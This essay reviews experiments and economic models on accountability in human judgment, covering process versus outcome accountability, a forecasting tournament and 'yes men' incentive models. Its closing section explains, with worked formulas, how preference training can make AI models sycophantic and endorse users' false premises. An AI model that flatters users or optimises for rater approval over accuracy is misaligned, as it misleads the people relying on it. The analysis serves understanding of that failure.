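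Accountability made no difference in either of these groups. Schillemans concluded from talking to participants afterwards that some had missed or ignored the announcement. The judges and legal professionals therefore received a more forceful one, telling them they would answer face to face to their peers and professors. Those who expected this recalled more evidence correctly (p = 0.008) and made fewer factual errors (p = 0.027) than those who did not. They were no more likely to weigh the arguments against each other in their written reasons, and many just listed them.

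These participants met most of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions. They learned beforehand that they would answer to a well-informed audience with a legitimate interest in the case, and they had no obvious way of knowing its views. Accountability most clearly affected memory and care, which we would expect extra effort to improve. Schillemans also reports an absence of recency bias, but the statistics for this group cover only recall, errors and reasoning style. The experiment split about 40 accountable people between two orders of evidence, so it could easily have missed a moderate bias.

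### When the error serves the person making it

*Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, by Lu, Miazek and Bocian (2025), examines the tendency to judge wrongdoers less harshly when we benefit from what they did. The researchers preregistered their predictions and analyses before collecting data. They expected accountability to reduce the bias, but it did not do so in three studies with 2,239 participants in total.

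In one of these studies, 967 people typed tongue twisters for a bonus and were told that they had made almost twice as many mistakes as another player. A "decider" then divided a penalty between the two, either fairly, by giving the participant the larger share, or unfairly, by giving it to the other player. Neither the decider nor the other player was real. On average, participants who gained from the unfair decision rated the decider's moral character at 4.33 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.13 among those who lost from the fair one. Accountability didn't reliably change this difference, but a difference of 0.2 points left little bias to remove, so this is a fairly weak test.

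The second study, with 644 participants, is more convincing. Participants read about people cheating in an exam, taking bribes or copying software illegally, and half expected to explain their judgments to an experimenter in a recorded interview. Participants rated the wrongdoer 0.37 points higher when they stood to benefit, and again accountability made no reliable difference. In the third study, everyone expected an interview, and half were to justify their judgments by norms of justice, which didn't reduce the bias either. Only the first two studies, with 1,611 people, therefore compared accountable participants with unaccountable ones. A further study of 641 people repeated this comparison and also found no reduction, whether participants expected to answer for their reasoning or for the accuracy of their judgments.

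Several of Lerner and Tetlock's conditions held. Participants learned that they would have to explain themselves before they judged anyone, they did not know the experimenter's views, and a researcher has an obvious reason to ask about people's answers. But they may not have taken the prospect seriously. They took part online, their pay did not depend on what they said, and Lu and colleagues suspect that they felt anonymous. The accountable and unaccountable groups also did not differ much in how far they expected to explain their judgments. In the interview study, accountable participants averaged 5.50 on a seven-point scale of this expectation, and unaccountable ones averaged 4.61, which is above "I am not sure".

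But this error probably doesn't come from too little thought. In *The self-interest bias in moral character judgment persists*, Miazek and Bocian (2025) varied how much mental capacity people had available for their judgments. The bias persisted with both more and less capacity across six preregistered studies with 1,680 participants. They conclude that correcting the bias probably requires people to notice it, recognize it as inappropriate, or both. If so, accountable participants may have thought harder but used the extra effort to find reasons why the person who had helped them wasn't so bad.

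Lu and colleagues found mixed support for this view when they explained the bias to participants and told them to judge by norms such as fairness. This eliminated the effect of self-interest on ratings of the decider in their first study, but it did not reduce the bias in the study of 641 people.

In an earlier experiment with 376 participants, Bocian and colleagues found that accountability eliminated the tendency to think better of the moral character of people we like. This result is harder to explain, because Lu and colleagues write that self-interest biases moral judgment largely by making us like people who benefit us. If accountability can remove the effect of liking, it should also remove much of the effect of self-interest. The earlier participants may have taken the coming interview more seriously, or the result may have been a fluke. The later studies are larger and so are better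 evidence on self-interest, but they did not repeat the earlier experiment.

### Racial gaps in a company's ratings

Laboratory studies had given some hope that accountability could reduce discrimination. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* reviews experiments in which students who expected to justify their decisions favored their own group less when distributing hypothetical rewards. In another experiment, accountability reduced bias against Hispanic people when students judged whether a fictional classmate was guilty of assault.

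*A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations* (2026) tested accountability at a company where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. It found no evidence that accountability narrowed the gap between the ratings of White employees and those of racial minorities. The researchers think it unlikely that the sample was too small or that managers weren't paying attention. Similar wording did change people's decisions in a separate online experiment, so the intervention could have an effect in some settings.

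Managers in this position probably can't meet Lerner and Tetlock's first condition, which is to learn of accountability before forming an opinion. A manager has usually worked with her employees for months before she rates them. Even if the announcement comes before the rating, she probably already has a view of each person, and she may have expressed it in meetings or earlier reviews. Accountability could then encourage her to defend that view. People who judge fictional employees online have no such history, which might explain why the wording worked on them.

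Managers may also know, or think they know, what their employer wants to see. Lu and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which the effect of accountability on performance ratings varied greatly, depending partly on whether raters answered to a superior or to the person they rated.

A racial gap in ratings could also come partly from earlier decisions about who received training, good assignments or help from colleagues, rather than from a manager's errors when rating employees. Even a manager who rated everyone fairly would not remove that part of the gap. The experiment is therefore strong evidence about whether this kind of accountability closes gaps in a workplace, but weaker evidence about whether it makes managers think more carefully.

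The explanation may make little practical difference to an employer. If companies normally introduce accountability after managers have formed their opinions, it will probably help less than the companies hope, even if Lerner and Tetlock are right.

### Whether the theory can fail

Defenders of Lerner and Tetlock's account can answer each null result by naming a condition the study may not have met. They can say that the online participants felt anonymous, that the managers already had opinions, and that self-interest isn't an error of too little thought. Each reply is plausible, but the account sets six conditions on the timing and the audience, and also requires that the error come from too little thought. If defenders can choose among these after seeing the result, almost nothing could count against the theory.

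Schillemans's study of students and regulators illustrates the danger. The order of evidence affected their judgments, an error close to the one that accountability removed in 1983. Some were told beforehand that an outside expert would review their judgments, so several of the conditions seem to have held. Accountability had no effect, and Schillemans takes this as confirmation that participants had missed the announcement. The conversations afterwards are some independent evidence that they had, but the null result isn't, because it would be explained equally well if they had read the announcement and it didn't help.

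Some of the theory's predictions were risky, however. Tetlock and Boettger predicted that accountability would make dilution worse when studies had found that it reduced bias. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt also doubted that Tetlock's findings would hold in cases of self-interest, long before Lu and colleagues tested this. City Ethics' *Summer Reading*, a commentary on Haidt's book *The Righteous Mind*, quotes him asking how likely people are to think open-mindedly when self-interest and strong emotions make them want a particular conclusion. Miazek and Bocian's studies are useful for a similar reason, because they tested whether self-interested judgments come from a lack of mental capacity without relying on accountability.

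Lerner and Tetlock (2003), in *Bridging Individual, Interpersonal, and Institutional Approaches to Judgment and Decision Making*, present their account as a framework for predicting when accountability will reduce bias, have no effect or make it worse. A fair test would use an error that other experiments have shown to shrink when people have more time or reason to think. Researchers would check that participants believed they would answer to a well-informed, legitimate audience whose views they didn't know, and would record their prediction in advance. Lu and colleagues came closest to this, but they asked participants only whether they expected to explain themselves, and they chose an error that more thought may not correct. If accountability failed to reduce the error in such an experiment, that would be strong evidence against the theory.

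## Answering for the process or for the outcome: experiments on people

A school can judge a teacher by her lesson plans and how clearly she teaches (process accountability) or by her students' test scores (outcome accountability). *Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) describes how this choice divides people in education, hiring and intelligence analysis. Supporters of process accountability consider it unfair and wasteful to judge people on results they can't control, because this mostly rewards the lucky. Supporters of outcome accountability think that pressure for results makes people find ways to control more than they thought they could. They also worry that someone who answers only for her methods can go through the approved motions, fail, and then say she followed best practice.

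People's preferences between process and outcome accountability seem to depend more on trust than on evidence. In a 2013 study of managers by Tetlock, Vieider, Patil and Grant, liberals tended to favor strict outcome accountability for companies that had to provide equal employment opportunities, while conservatives tended to favor it for public school teachers. When told that teachers had responded by manipulating test scores, liberals mostly blamed the system and wanted to judge teachers on process instead, while conservatives wanted stricter outcome accountability. The two groups swapped positions when told that personnel managers had manipulated their figures on minority advancement.

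### The early case for process accountability

The early experiments favored process accountability. Simonson and Staw (1992), in *Deescalation strategies*, studied people who had invested in a failing course of action and could invest more. Those who expected to answer for how they made the decision invested less than those who expected to answer for how it turned out. A plausible explanation is that a manager judged on whether her project succeeds may keep funding it in the hope of rescuing it, but if she only has to show that she reasoned well, she can drop the project and explain why.

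Siegel-Jacobs and Yates (1996) reported that process accountability also improved people's probability judgments. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and von Helversen (2017), in *Justifying the judgment process affects neither judgment accuracy, nor strategy use*, point out that it improved calibration in only one of the two experiments. A person is well calibrated if the things she calls 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. In the other experiment it improved discrimination, which is how well people's probabilities separate what is true from what isn't. It didn't improve overall accuracy in either experiment. Process-accountable people also made more use of irrelevant information, as did the students who predicted Robert's grades from his tennis.

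*What I do or how I do it* (2021), a paper on accountability at work, describes an experiment by Brtek and Motowidlo (2002) in which participants watched recorded job interviews and predicted how well the candidates would perform. Those who had to answer for their process were more systematic and made more accurate predictions.

Siegel-Jacobs and Yates suggested that process accountability is less stressful than outcome accountability, because people know they are safe if they can defend their methods. Stress might make people who answer for results think more rigidly, especially when luck plays a large part. Process accountability might also guide people by directing their attention to how to make a good decision, whereas they compared outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball player.

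Neither explanation has much support. Sluga, whose dissertation *Hour of Judgment* reviews these experiments, knew of only one study that had measured stress, and its participants were about equally stressed under both kinds of accountability. Process accountability can't have given people much guidance either, because most experimenters told them they would have to explain their reasoning but not what good reasoning was. Sluga thinks there is more evidence that people who are accountable for their process process information more thoroughly, though this evidence is mixed. Dalla Via and colleagues tracked people's eye movements and found that they searched harder under process accountability, but Siegel-Jacobs and Yates found no difference in how much information people acquired.

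The result on failing investments has not held up well. Schulz-Hardt, Rollwage and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of process and outcome accountability on escalating commitment*, repeated Simonson and Staw's experiment as closely as they could and could not reproduce its results. Their second experiment, with more participants and a stronger accountability manipulation, also found no effect of either kind of accountability. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for Staw's influential 1976 experiment on the underlying tendency to escalate commitment. Simonson and Staw's finding may still be true in some settings, but two failed attempts to reproduce it are a good reason not to rest the case for process accountability on it.

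### When the parts of a problem interact

Process accountability may also help with some kinds of judgment and not others. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (de Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three studies in which people predicted a number from several cues. As Sluga describes the task, participants played marketing managers who predicted the popularity of a phone for elderly people from its color, size, shape and keyboard layout. They saw the true popularity after each prediction, so they could gradually learn which features mattered. Process-accountable participants knew they would have to justify their way of determining a phone's popularity and would be judged only on the quality of their argument. Outcome-accountable participants knew they would be judged only on their accuracy.

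Process accountability led to better predictions when each feature added a fixed amount to popularity, but not when the effect of one feature depended on the others. Hoffmann and colleagues later used a similar pair of tasks, and their formulas make the difference easy to see. Their participants estimated how toxic various bugs were, on a scale from 0 to 50, from four visible features such as the length of the legs and the number of spots. If we call the features *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* and score each from 0 to 5, the simple version was:

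toxicity = 4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d*

The complex version was:

toxicity = (4*a* + 3*b* + 2*c* + *d* + 2*abc* + *bcd*) / 8.5

In the simple version, one more point of *a* always adds 4 to the toxicity. In the complex version, it adds about 0.5 if *b* and *c* are both 0, and about 6.4 if they are both 5. People can solve the simple version by working out how much each feature adds and summing the amounts. This works badly in the complex version, where they do better by remembering earlier bugs and judging which ones the new bug resembles.

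According to de Langhe and colleagues, process accountability makes people better at weighing and adding up information but doesn't change how they use remembered examples. This fits the earlier finding that accountability reduces errors that come from too little thought. A person who has to explain her judgment can check more carefully how she weighed the information, but expecting to do so probably doesn't improve her memory of the examples.

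Patil and colleagues cite this work as evidence that outcome accountability improved performance on the complex tasks, which seems to overstate the finding. De Langhe and colleagues wrote only that the advantage of process accountability did not extend to those tasks, and Sluga describes the two groups' accuracy on them as very similar.

Sluga repeated the simple phone task with students from the same university's participant pool. Process accountability again seemed to help, but the effect was about half as large as in the original, and the statistical evidence for it was inconclusive. Sluga also asked participants how confident they were in their predictions, and the two groups were about equally well calibrated. This counts somewhat against the earlier result on probabilities, although the tasks were quite different.

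Hoffmann and colleagues found that having to justify judgments didn't improve accuracy in either kind of task. Their participants made 250 judgments with feedback and then judged new bugs without it. The justification group had to explain 20 of the 250, at moments they couldn't predict, well enough for another person to make the same judgment. With the complex formula, this group's average error on the new bugs was 6.2 points, compared with 5.5 for people who justified nothing. With the simple formula, where process accountability should have helped, the errors were 6.2 and 5.8, and the results favored "no improvement" over "improvement" by about 11 to 1.

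Having to give reasons made people slightly less confident immediately afterwards. But most of the reasons were superficial, and people who gave better reasons were no more accurate.

These experiments don't directly contradict those of de Langhe and colleagues, because they compared process accountability with no accountability rather than with outcome accountability. Hoffmann and colleagues suggest that process accountability may do nothing for accuracy, and looks helpful only because outcome accountability makes judgments worse. This is possible, but their design makes it hard to tell. Everyone in their experiments earned money for accurate judgments, so even the people who justified nothing were in a sense answering for their results. In that case, the experiments show only that adding occasional justifications to a reward for accuracy doesn't help.

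### A ten-month forecasting tournament

Most of these experiments lasted a single session and used problems whose answers the experimenters knew. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested accountability over ten months, on questions about events that had not yet been decided. The study took place in the fourth year of a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services. Between August 2014 and June 2015, 1,850 volunteers, nearly all with university degrees, could answer up to 137 questions, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile before June 2015. They gave probabilities, wrote down their reasons, and could update their forecasts until a question closed.

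The researchers assigned these volunteers at random to one of three kinds of accountability. One group answered only for accuracy and another only for the quality of its forecasting process. The third had hybrid accountability, under which accuracy and process counted equally. About a third of the people in each group worked alone and the rest worked in teams. Everyone first took a 90-minute course with guidelines for good forecasting, such as asking how often similar events had happened and reviewing their own mistakes.

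Scoring someone's process is harder than scoring her accuracy. Chang and colleagues gave each forecaster up to 100 points for it, half of them for behavior. They looked through the previous three years of the tournament for habits that had gone with accurate forecasting, and settled on four main ones:

- how many forecasts a person made per question
- how many links she included in her written reasons
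- how often she clicked on news stories on the tournament's site
- how many of her comments she marked as especially useful

Each habit counted equally. The worst forecaster received 0 points and the best received 50. The forecasters knew roughly how this part of the score worked, but not which habits it included.

The other 50 points came from peers, trained forecasters who were not competing with the participants. They read each participant's written reasons without seeing her name or forecast, and rated each explanation from 1 to 5 on how much it helped them with their own forecasts and how insightfully it applied the guidelines. Each explanation received about 11 ratings on average, and the researchers corrected for unusually harsh or lenient raters. Hiding the forecast made it harder for raters to reward someone merely for agreeing with them about the probability, although her reasons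 may often have revealed it.

### How the Brier score works

The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, which compares each probability with what happened. An option that came true counts as 1 and any other option as 0. For each option, we take the difference between the forecast and this number, square it, and add up the squares. Suppose a forecaster gives option A a 75% chance and option B a 25% chance, and A happens. Her score is:

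(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If B had happened instead, she would have scored 1.125. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 2. Someone who always says 50% on questions with two options scores 0.5.

Forecasters can't expect to improve their Brier scores, where lower is better, by exaggerating or hedging. If a forecaster believes an event has a 75% chance of happening, she can expect an average score of 0.375 if she says 75%, 0.5 if she claims to be certain it will happen, and 0.42 if she says 60%. This makes the score a good basis for outcome accountability, because it gives forecasters a reason to report what they believe.

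### What the forecasters gained and lost

Chang and colleagues compared the groups by averaging the members' forecasts within each group and scoring that average. They also measured how often reading a forecaster's reasons led people to change their own forecasts.

| What forecasters answered for | Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed a reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |
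| Process and outcome | 0.297 | 9.9% |
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |

Outcome accountability produced the most accurate forecasts, though the gap isn't enormous. On a question with two options, someone who gave the right answer a 63% chance would get a Brier score of 0.277, and someone who gave it 59% would get 0.330. Among individuals, the difference between outcome and process accountability was only borderline significant on the Brier score and was not reliable on a second measure of accuracy.

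Chang and colleagues expected process accountability to do better early in the tournament, since approved methods protect beginners from common mistakes, and outcome accountability to overtake it as people learned from experience. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on the early questions, but those who answered for outcomes did better on the later ones, as predicted. Experiments that last an hour are too short to detect this kind of learning.

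The reason the process group fell behind is less clear. In all three groups, people who reported using the guidelines more often were more accurate, and the process group had the greatest incentive to use them. Chang and colleagues think that attention to approved methods may have discouraged people from experimenting with better ones. Another possibility is that the habits in the process score were useful only when people had a good reason for them. In earlier years, when nobody earned process points for frequent updating, forecasters who updated often tended to be more accurate. They may have updated because the news had changed their minds, while some people in the process group may have done it to look diligent.

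The result also has simpler explanations. The researchers told the outcome group to aim for accuracy and told the process group that it would be evaluated on something else, then compared the two groups on accuracy. People tend to put more effort into what they are evaluated on. Outcome-accountable forecasters also received accuracy scores about three times a month, while the others received process scores monthly, although everyone could see how the questions had turned out. Chang and colleagues accept that better guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group. The researchers designed their process scoring with unusual care, so the tournament is strong evidence against that way of scoring a process, but weaker evidence against process accountability in general.

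People held accountable for their process wrote explanations that more often led others to change their forecasts. About 85% of all changes made the reader more accurate. But readers who changed their forecasts gained no more accuracy from the process group's explanations than from anyone else's. Persuading people more often helps when most changes are improvements, as they were here, but it could do harm where the writers are often wrong.

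Chang and colleagues also report that unaccountable forecasters did much worse, scoring 0.411, but this comparison is the weakest part of the study. They recruited these forecasters separately, through media coverage of earlier tournaments, and used a different website. They say in one place that they randomly divided the new recruits between outcome accountability and no accountability, but in another that they did not assign people to the unaccountable group at random and that the groups were poorly matched.

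The unaccountable forecasters also received no training and no feedback. The lack of training probably mattered little, because untrained forecasters who were accountable for outcomes scored 0.269, about as well as the trained ones. The lack of feedback could matter a great deal, because people who never learn how their forecasts turned out have little chance to improve, whether or not anyone holds them accountable.

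### Answering for both

Hybrid accountability looks like an attractive compromise in these results. Individual forecasters in the hybrid group were about as accurate as those who answered only for outcomes, and their explanations were nearly as persuasive as the process group's. Many organizations already use some form of hybrid accountability. Patil and colleagues give the example of investment firms that limit the risks staff may take and reward them for the returns they earn within those limits.

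They also warn that such systems often go wrong. In research on teams, people rewarded for both individual and collective results tended to concentrate on one and neglect the other. Competing goals can also delay decisions. The tournament may have avoided these problems because its two goals were fairly compatible. A forecaster who reads more news and explains herself clearly will often be more accurate as well. The goals would conflict more for a surgeon whose hospital judges her on both thorough paperwork and the number of patients she treats.

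Researchers also disagree about which kind of accountability makes people try new methods. Chang and colleagues, like Patil and colleagues, expect outcome accountability to do so, because it leaves people free to use whatever works. *What I do or how I do it* reports the opposite, based on two surveys of employees, with 361 and 438 respondents, and a laboratory experiment with 211 people. Process accountability was associated with more exploration of new approaches, and outcome accountability with less. The paper argues that people can easily defend an old method by its past results, but that those results poorly explain why they chose it. The studies also partly supported the idea that people explore most when they are accountable for both process and outcome.

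The length of the studies may explain some of this disagreement. New methods often do worse at first, so a person who will soon answer for her results has good reason to avoid them. She has time to recover from some failures and learn from them if she is judged over ten months and more than a hundred questions. Having an approved method to follow probably matters too. The argument in *What I do or how I do it* is about situations without one, while Chang and colleagues taught their forecasters a set of guidelines and judged the process group partly on how well it applied them.

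### Combining nine experiments

*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (Sharon, Drach-Zahavy and Srulovici, 2022) combined nine experiments from seven papers. On average, performance was 0.09 standard deviations higher under outcome accountability than under process accountability, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

Sharon and colleagues then divided the experiments by task complexity. In six experiments with complex tasks, outcome accountability did better by 0.48 standard deviations. In three with simple tasks, process accountability did better by 0.96 standard deviations, a large effect. They suggest that complex tasks already use up most of people's mental capacity, so also having to monitor their own reasoning overloads them.

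This pattern resembles what de Langhe and colleagues found, but the evidence for it is weak. The experiments disagreed far more than chance would explain, which makes their averages hard to interpret. Sharon and colleagues put the heterogeneity at 96%, meaning that nearly all the variation between the results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than luck in who took part. Dividing the tasks by complexity should have explained much of this variation, but heterogeneity was still 92% among the complex tasks and 84% among the simple ones.

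The division between simple and complex tasks is also fragile. Two doctoral students in nursing rated each task from 0 to 3 on three aspects of complexity. The maximum total was 9, but no task scored more than 3. The "complex" tasks scored 2 or 3 and the "simple" ones 0 or 1, so a single point could move a task from one group to the other. Forecasting world politics for ten months received the same score as predicting the popularity of phones. Sharon and colleagues also included only one comparison from de Langhe and colleagues and classed it as complex, although that work mainly found a difference between simple and complex tasks.

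Sharon and colleagues' table of sample sizes appears to contain errors. For the forecasting tournament, it lists 207 people under outcome accountability and 215 under process accountability. Those two numbers are swapped, and they count only the forecasters who worked alone, leaving out the roughly 800 who worked in teams. The same numbers appear beside an unrelated experiment, the second of two by Davis and colleagues using a computer simulation. The first had only 90 participants, so the tournament's numbers were probably copied into the wrong row. For another experiment, the table lists 80 people under outcome accountability and none under process accountability, which would leave no groups to compare. The listed sizes add up to 1,362, but Sharon and colleagues report a total of 1,080.

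The repetition is probably a slip in the table that didn't affect the calculations. Larger samples give narrower margins of error, and the reported margins are about right for 1,080 people but too wide for 1,362. If the calculations had included the repeated numbers, the Davis experiment would have counted more than four times as much as it should.

However, the same calculation points to a more serious problem, which is that the margins are too narrow. They are about what they would be if all nine experiments measured a single effect, but a heterogeneity of 96% means that they didn't. A method that allowed for these differences would give much wider margins, especially for the three simple tasks. The review is useful evidence that neither kind of accountability is better in every situation. Its claim about complexity is a reasonable hypothesis, but the evidence is too weak for employers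 to rely on it when choosing how to evaluate employees.

### Whether the evaluator's standard is known

Patil and colleagues raise two objections that apply to most of the laboratory experiments, including those that favored process accountability. The first is that the two groups may have felt unequally respected. Experimenters usually told process-accountable people that someone would interview them about their thinking, which suggests that their views are worth hearing. Outcome-accountable people often got no interview, only a bonus for good results. If people work harder when they feel respected, process accountability would look better for reasons unrelated to process. The second objection is that changing one or two words can turn a polite request for an explanation into a demand, so an experiment's effect may depend on details that its designers hardly noticed.

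Their other, more fundamental objection is that the groups in most of these experiments differed not only in what they answered for but also in how much they knew about the evaluator's standard. Process-accountable people did not know what the evaluator considered good reasoning, while outcome-accountable people often knew the standard they had to meet, such as the predictions of a statistical model or the judgments of experts. The benefits of process accountability may come from this uncertainty, since an audience whose views are unknown is one of the conditions for careful thinking in Lerner and Tetlock's 1999 list.

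In most workplaces, people know the standard because the organization writes down its procedures, trains newcomers in them and checks that everyone complies. An employee who answers for her process can then conform by following the approved procedure, whether or not it suits the problem. Brown's advertising professionals did something somewhat similar when they favored their own department's way of judging an ad.

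A later experiment by Patil, Tetlock and Mellers, in which participants predicted the performance of job applicants, supports this argument. According to Sluga, participants did better under outcome accountability than under process accountability when the process standard was specific but wrong for the task. We would expect this if people conform to a known standard, although the experiment doesn't show how they would have done with an unknown one.

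Some of the other results fit too. Hoffmann and colleagues told participants that a good explanation was one that would let another person make the same judgment, and found no benefit from process accountability. In the tournament, process-accountable forecasters knew the guidelines and received examples of highly rated explanations, but were less accurate than the outcome group. However, neither study included a process-accountable group that didn't know the standard, so we can't tell whether knowing it made the difference. Chang and colleagues also designed the tournament guidelines to be too loose to follow mechanically.

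A proper test would hold some people accountable for their process and others for their outcomes, and tell only half of each group how the evaluator will judge them. If Patil and colleagues are right, process accountability should help mainly when people don't know how they will be judged. Even then, it might make their thinking more complex but no more accurate, since accountability to an unknown audience made predictions worse when some of the information was irrelevant.

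If the benefit does depend on people not knowing the evaluator's standard, it will be hard to sustain outside the laboratory. An experimenter can hide the standard for an hour, but an employer who evaluates her staff's reasoning every month has to tell them how they did, and from this they can gradually work out what sort of reasoning she likes.

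## Why rewarding approval favours agreement over accuracy

An employee who gets regular feedback learns what her boss likes to hear. Economists have modeled what she does with this knowledge, assuming that everyone involved is rational and self-interested. When people conform in such a model, they do so because it benefits them, not because they are nervous, polite or lazy. Similar reasoning helps explain sycophancy in AI models, since training makes them more likely to produce whatever earns a high score.

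### Paying a worker to match the boss

Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, considered firms in which bosses evaluate workers subjectively. *Why Yes Men*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, gives a plain version of the model. A boss wants a worker to investigate some question, but nobody will ever learn the right answer. She can compare his report only with her own rougher impression, so she pays him more when the two are close. This gives him a reason to investigate, because careful work will bring him closer to a roughly accurate impression than guessing would. It also gives him a reason to find out what her impression is.

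Here is an invented example. The boss wants to know whether a product will sell, and the two answers are equally likely. The worker's research is right 80% of the time and the boss's hunch is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. If he reports what his research suggests, he matches her when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

As long as he knows nothing else about her hunch, honest reporting is his best strategy. Guessing would match her hunch 50% of the time, and reporting the opposite of his research would match it 44% of the time. So he reports honestly, and she gets a report that is 80% accurate.

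Now suppose he overhears a remark that matches the boss's hunch 90% of the time. By reporting whatever the remark suggests, he raises his matches from 56% to 90%. The accuracy of his report falls from 80% to 58%:

0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58

He will follow the remark even when his research contradicts it, because in those cases the boss still agrees with the remark about 88% of the time. She is now paying for a report slightly less accurate than her original hunch. If she doesn't know about the remark, she will also be overconfident. When she and this worker agree, they are right only 60% of the time, compared with about 86% for her and an honest worker, because his report is a noisy copy of her own opinion.

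The payment scheme encourages eavesdropping far more than the research it was meant to encourage. Research that turns a guess into an 80% accurate answer raises the worker's matches by 6 points, and overhearing the remark raises them by another 34.

Prendergast concluded that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers stay honest, although a worker who earns the same whatever he reports has little reason to do any research. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, replied that a well-designed contract can produce both effort and honesty. In the invented example, the boss might achieve this by asking the worker for the probability that she holds a given view, and paying him by something like the Brier score. If the remark suggests that the product will sell, he should answer 92% when his research agrees and 88%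 when it doesn't, so she can work out what his research found. But she would have to know exactly how accurate each piece of information is, and he would have to care about a difference of four percentage points.

A simpler precaution is for the boss to keep her opinion to herself. She has good reason to do so in Prendergast's model, because a worker who already knows her opinion gains nothing from research. *Why Yes Men* points out that bosses with yes-men usually make their opinions clear instead. It attributes this to the bosses' own superiors, who may think less of a manager whose subordinates disagree with her.

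Tetlock assumed that people conform to save effort, but Prendergast's worker might put a great deal of effort into it.

### Seeing the decision but not the result

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, showed that a boss who sees what an expert decided may encourage conformity, even if she eventually learns the truth and can reward accuracy directly. The experts in this model want to look competent but don't know whether they are.

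A fund manager deciding whether to sell or hold can illustrate Prat's main example. A crash and a calm market are equally likely, and half of all managers are good. A good manager always recognizes a coming crash, but when the market will stay calm, a good manager's reading is no better than a coin flip. A bad manager's reading is a coin flip in either case.

Suppose investors see only whether the manager made the right choice. Being right makes him look good, so he does best to act on his own reading of the market. On average, managers who do this are right five times out of eight.

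If investors also see his trades, and assume that he is acting on his own reading, they judge him as follows:

| Decision | Market | Chance that he is a good manager |
|---|---|---|
| Sell | Crash | 2/3 |
| Sell | Calm | 1/2 |
| Hold | Crash | 0 |
| Hold | Calm | 1/2 |

Selling never looks worse than holding, and before a crash it looks much better. The manager will therefore sell no matter what he thinks of the market. His investors get the right choice only half the time and learn nothing about how good he is.

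The manager is doing what investors expect a good manager to do, not copying anyone's opinion of the market. Brown's advertising professionals similarly favored the kind of reasoning their departments respected. The manager would have no incentive to do this if good managers were also good at recognizing calm markets. In this example, investors can safely look at the trades if a good manager recognizes a calm market at least 75% of the time.

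In Prat's model, only the fear of turning out to be wrong deters conformity. If investors can see the manager's decision but are unlikely to see its result, he is harder to keep honest. Prat gives the example of a health reform, whose provisions the public can read immediately but whose effects take years to appear.

Some evidence supports this, though it isn't strong. In 1992 Lakonishok and colleagues found that American pension funds did worse than mutual funds, although pension investors usually discuss strategy with their managers and mutual fund investors mostly look at returns. Prat's model would predict this, but the two kinds of fund differ in other ways too. Fox and Van Weelden, in *Costly transparency*, found that an expert's decisions can become worse for the person relying on them when that person sees the results, if one kind of mistake does more harm than the other.

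According to Gersen and Stephenson's *Over-Accountability* (2014), the problem in such models is that the evaluator knows less than the official she is evaluating. Even a perfectly rational evaluator may reward bad decisions, because they are the ones she would expect from a good official. One result is pandering, in which an official chooses a popular policy while believing an unpopular one would serve the public better.

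A person who rates chatbot answers is in a similarly weak position because she sees what the model wrote but seldom what would happen if someone acted on it. The user's message often reveals what he believes, so the prompt can contain the equivalent of the overheard remark. Preference training can produce the same result mechanically, even if the model doesn't care about its reputation.

### From comparisons to a reward

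The Bradley–Terry formula converts scores into predicted choices. If we turn it around, it tells us what scores the reward model will learn from raters' choices. Suppose that raters prefer answer A to answer B with probability *P*. With enough data, a sufficiently flexible reward model will settle on the gap

*r*(A) − *r*(B) = ln(*P* / (1 − *P*))

where ln is the natural logarithm. If 62% of raters prefer an answer that endorses a user's false belief to one that corrects it, the gap is about 0.5 in favor of endorsing it. The reward model gets no separate information about which answer is true. It learns to value truth only as far as raters did.

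In the standard formulation of the next stage, developers look for the language model that maximizes

average reward − β × KL(trained model, base model)

The KL divergence measures how much the trained model's answers differ from the base model's. It is the average of ln(π(*y*) / π_base(*y*)) over the trained model's answers, where π(*y*) and π_base(*y*) are the probabilities that the trained and base models give answer *y* to a prompt. The base model is the model before reinforcement learning, and it has usually already been through instruction tuning. The number β sets how heavily developers penalize this divergence.

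The best solution for each prompt is

π*(*y*) = π_base(*y*) × e^(*r*(*y*)/β) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, we can rearrange the formula to express *r* in terms of π* and put it back into the quantity that developers want to maximize. That quantity becomes

β ln *Z* − β × KL(trained model, π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the trained model. The second is zero when the trained model equals π* and negative otherwise, so no other model can do better.

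Training multiplies the probability of each answer by a factor that grows exponentially with the answer's reward. It can make a rare answer common if the reward is high enough, but it can't produce an answer that the base model would never give.

### How a mild preference becomes a strong tendency

Suppose a prompt contains a false premise, which the base model endorses 30% of the time and corrects 70% of the time. Every answer that endorses it scores 0.5 more than every answer that corrects it, and β is 0.25. The odds of endorsing the premise start at 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. Training multiplies them by e^(0.5/0.25) = e², or about 7.4, which raises them to 3.17. The trained model therefore endorses the false premise 76% of the time.

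The result depends heavily on the penalty for drift:

| β | Chance of endorsing the false premise |
|---|---|
| No training | 30% |
| 1 | 41% |
| 0.5 | 54% |
| 0.25 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 98% |

A reward gap of 0.5 means that raters preferred agreement only 62% of the time. Even so, a model trained with a small enough penalty will agree almost always, because training favours the highest-scoring answers, even if their lead is small, rather than reproducing the split in the raters' votes.

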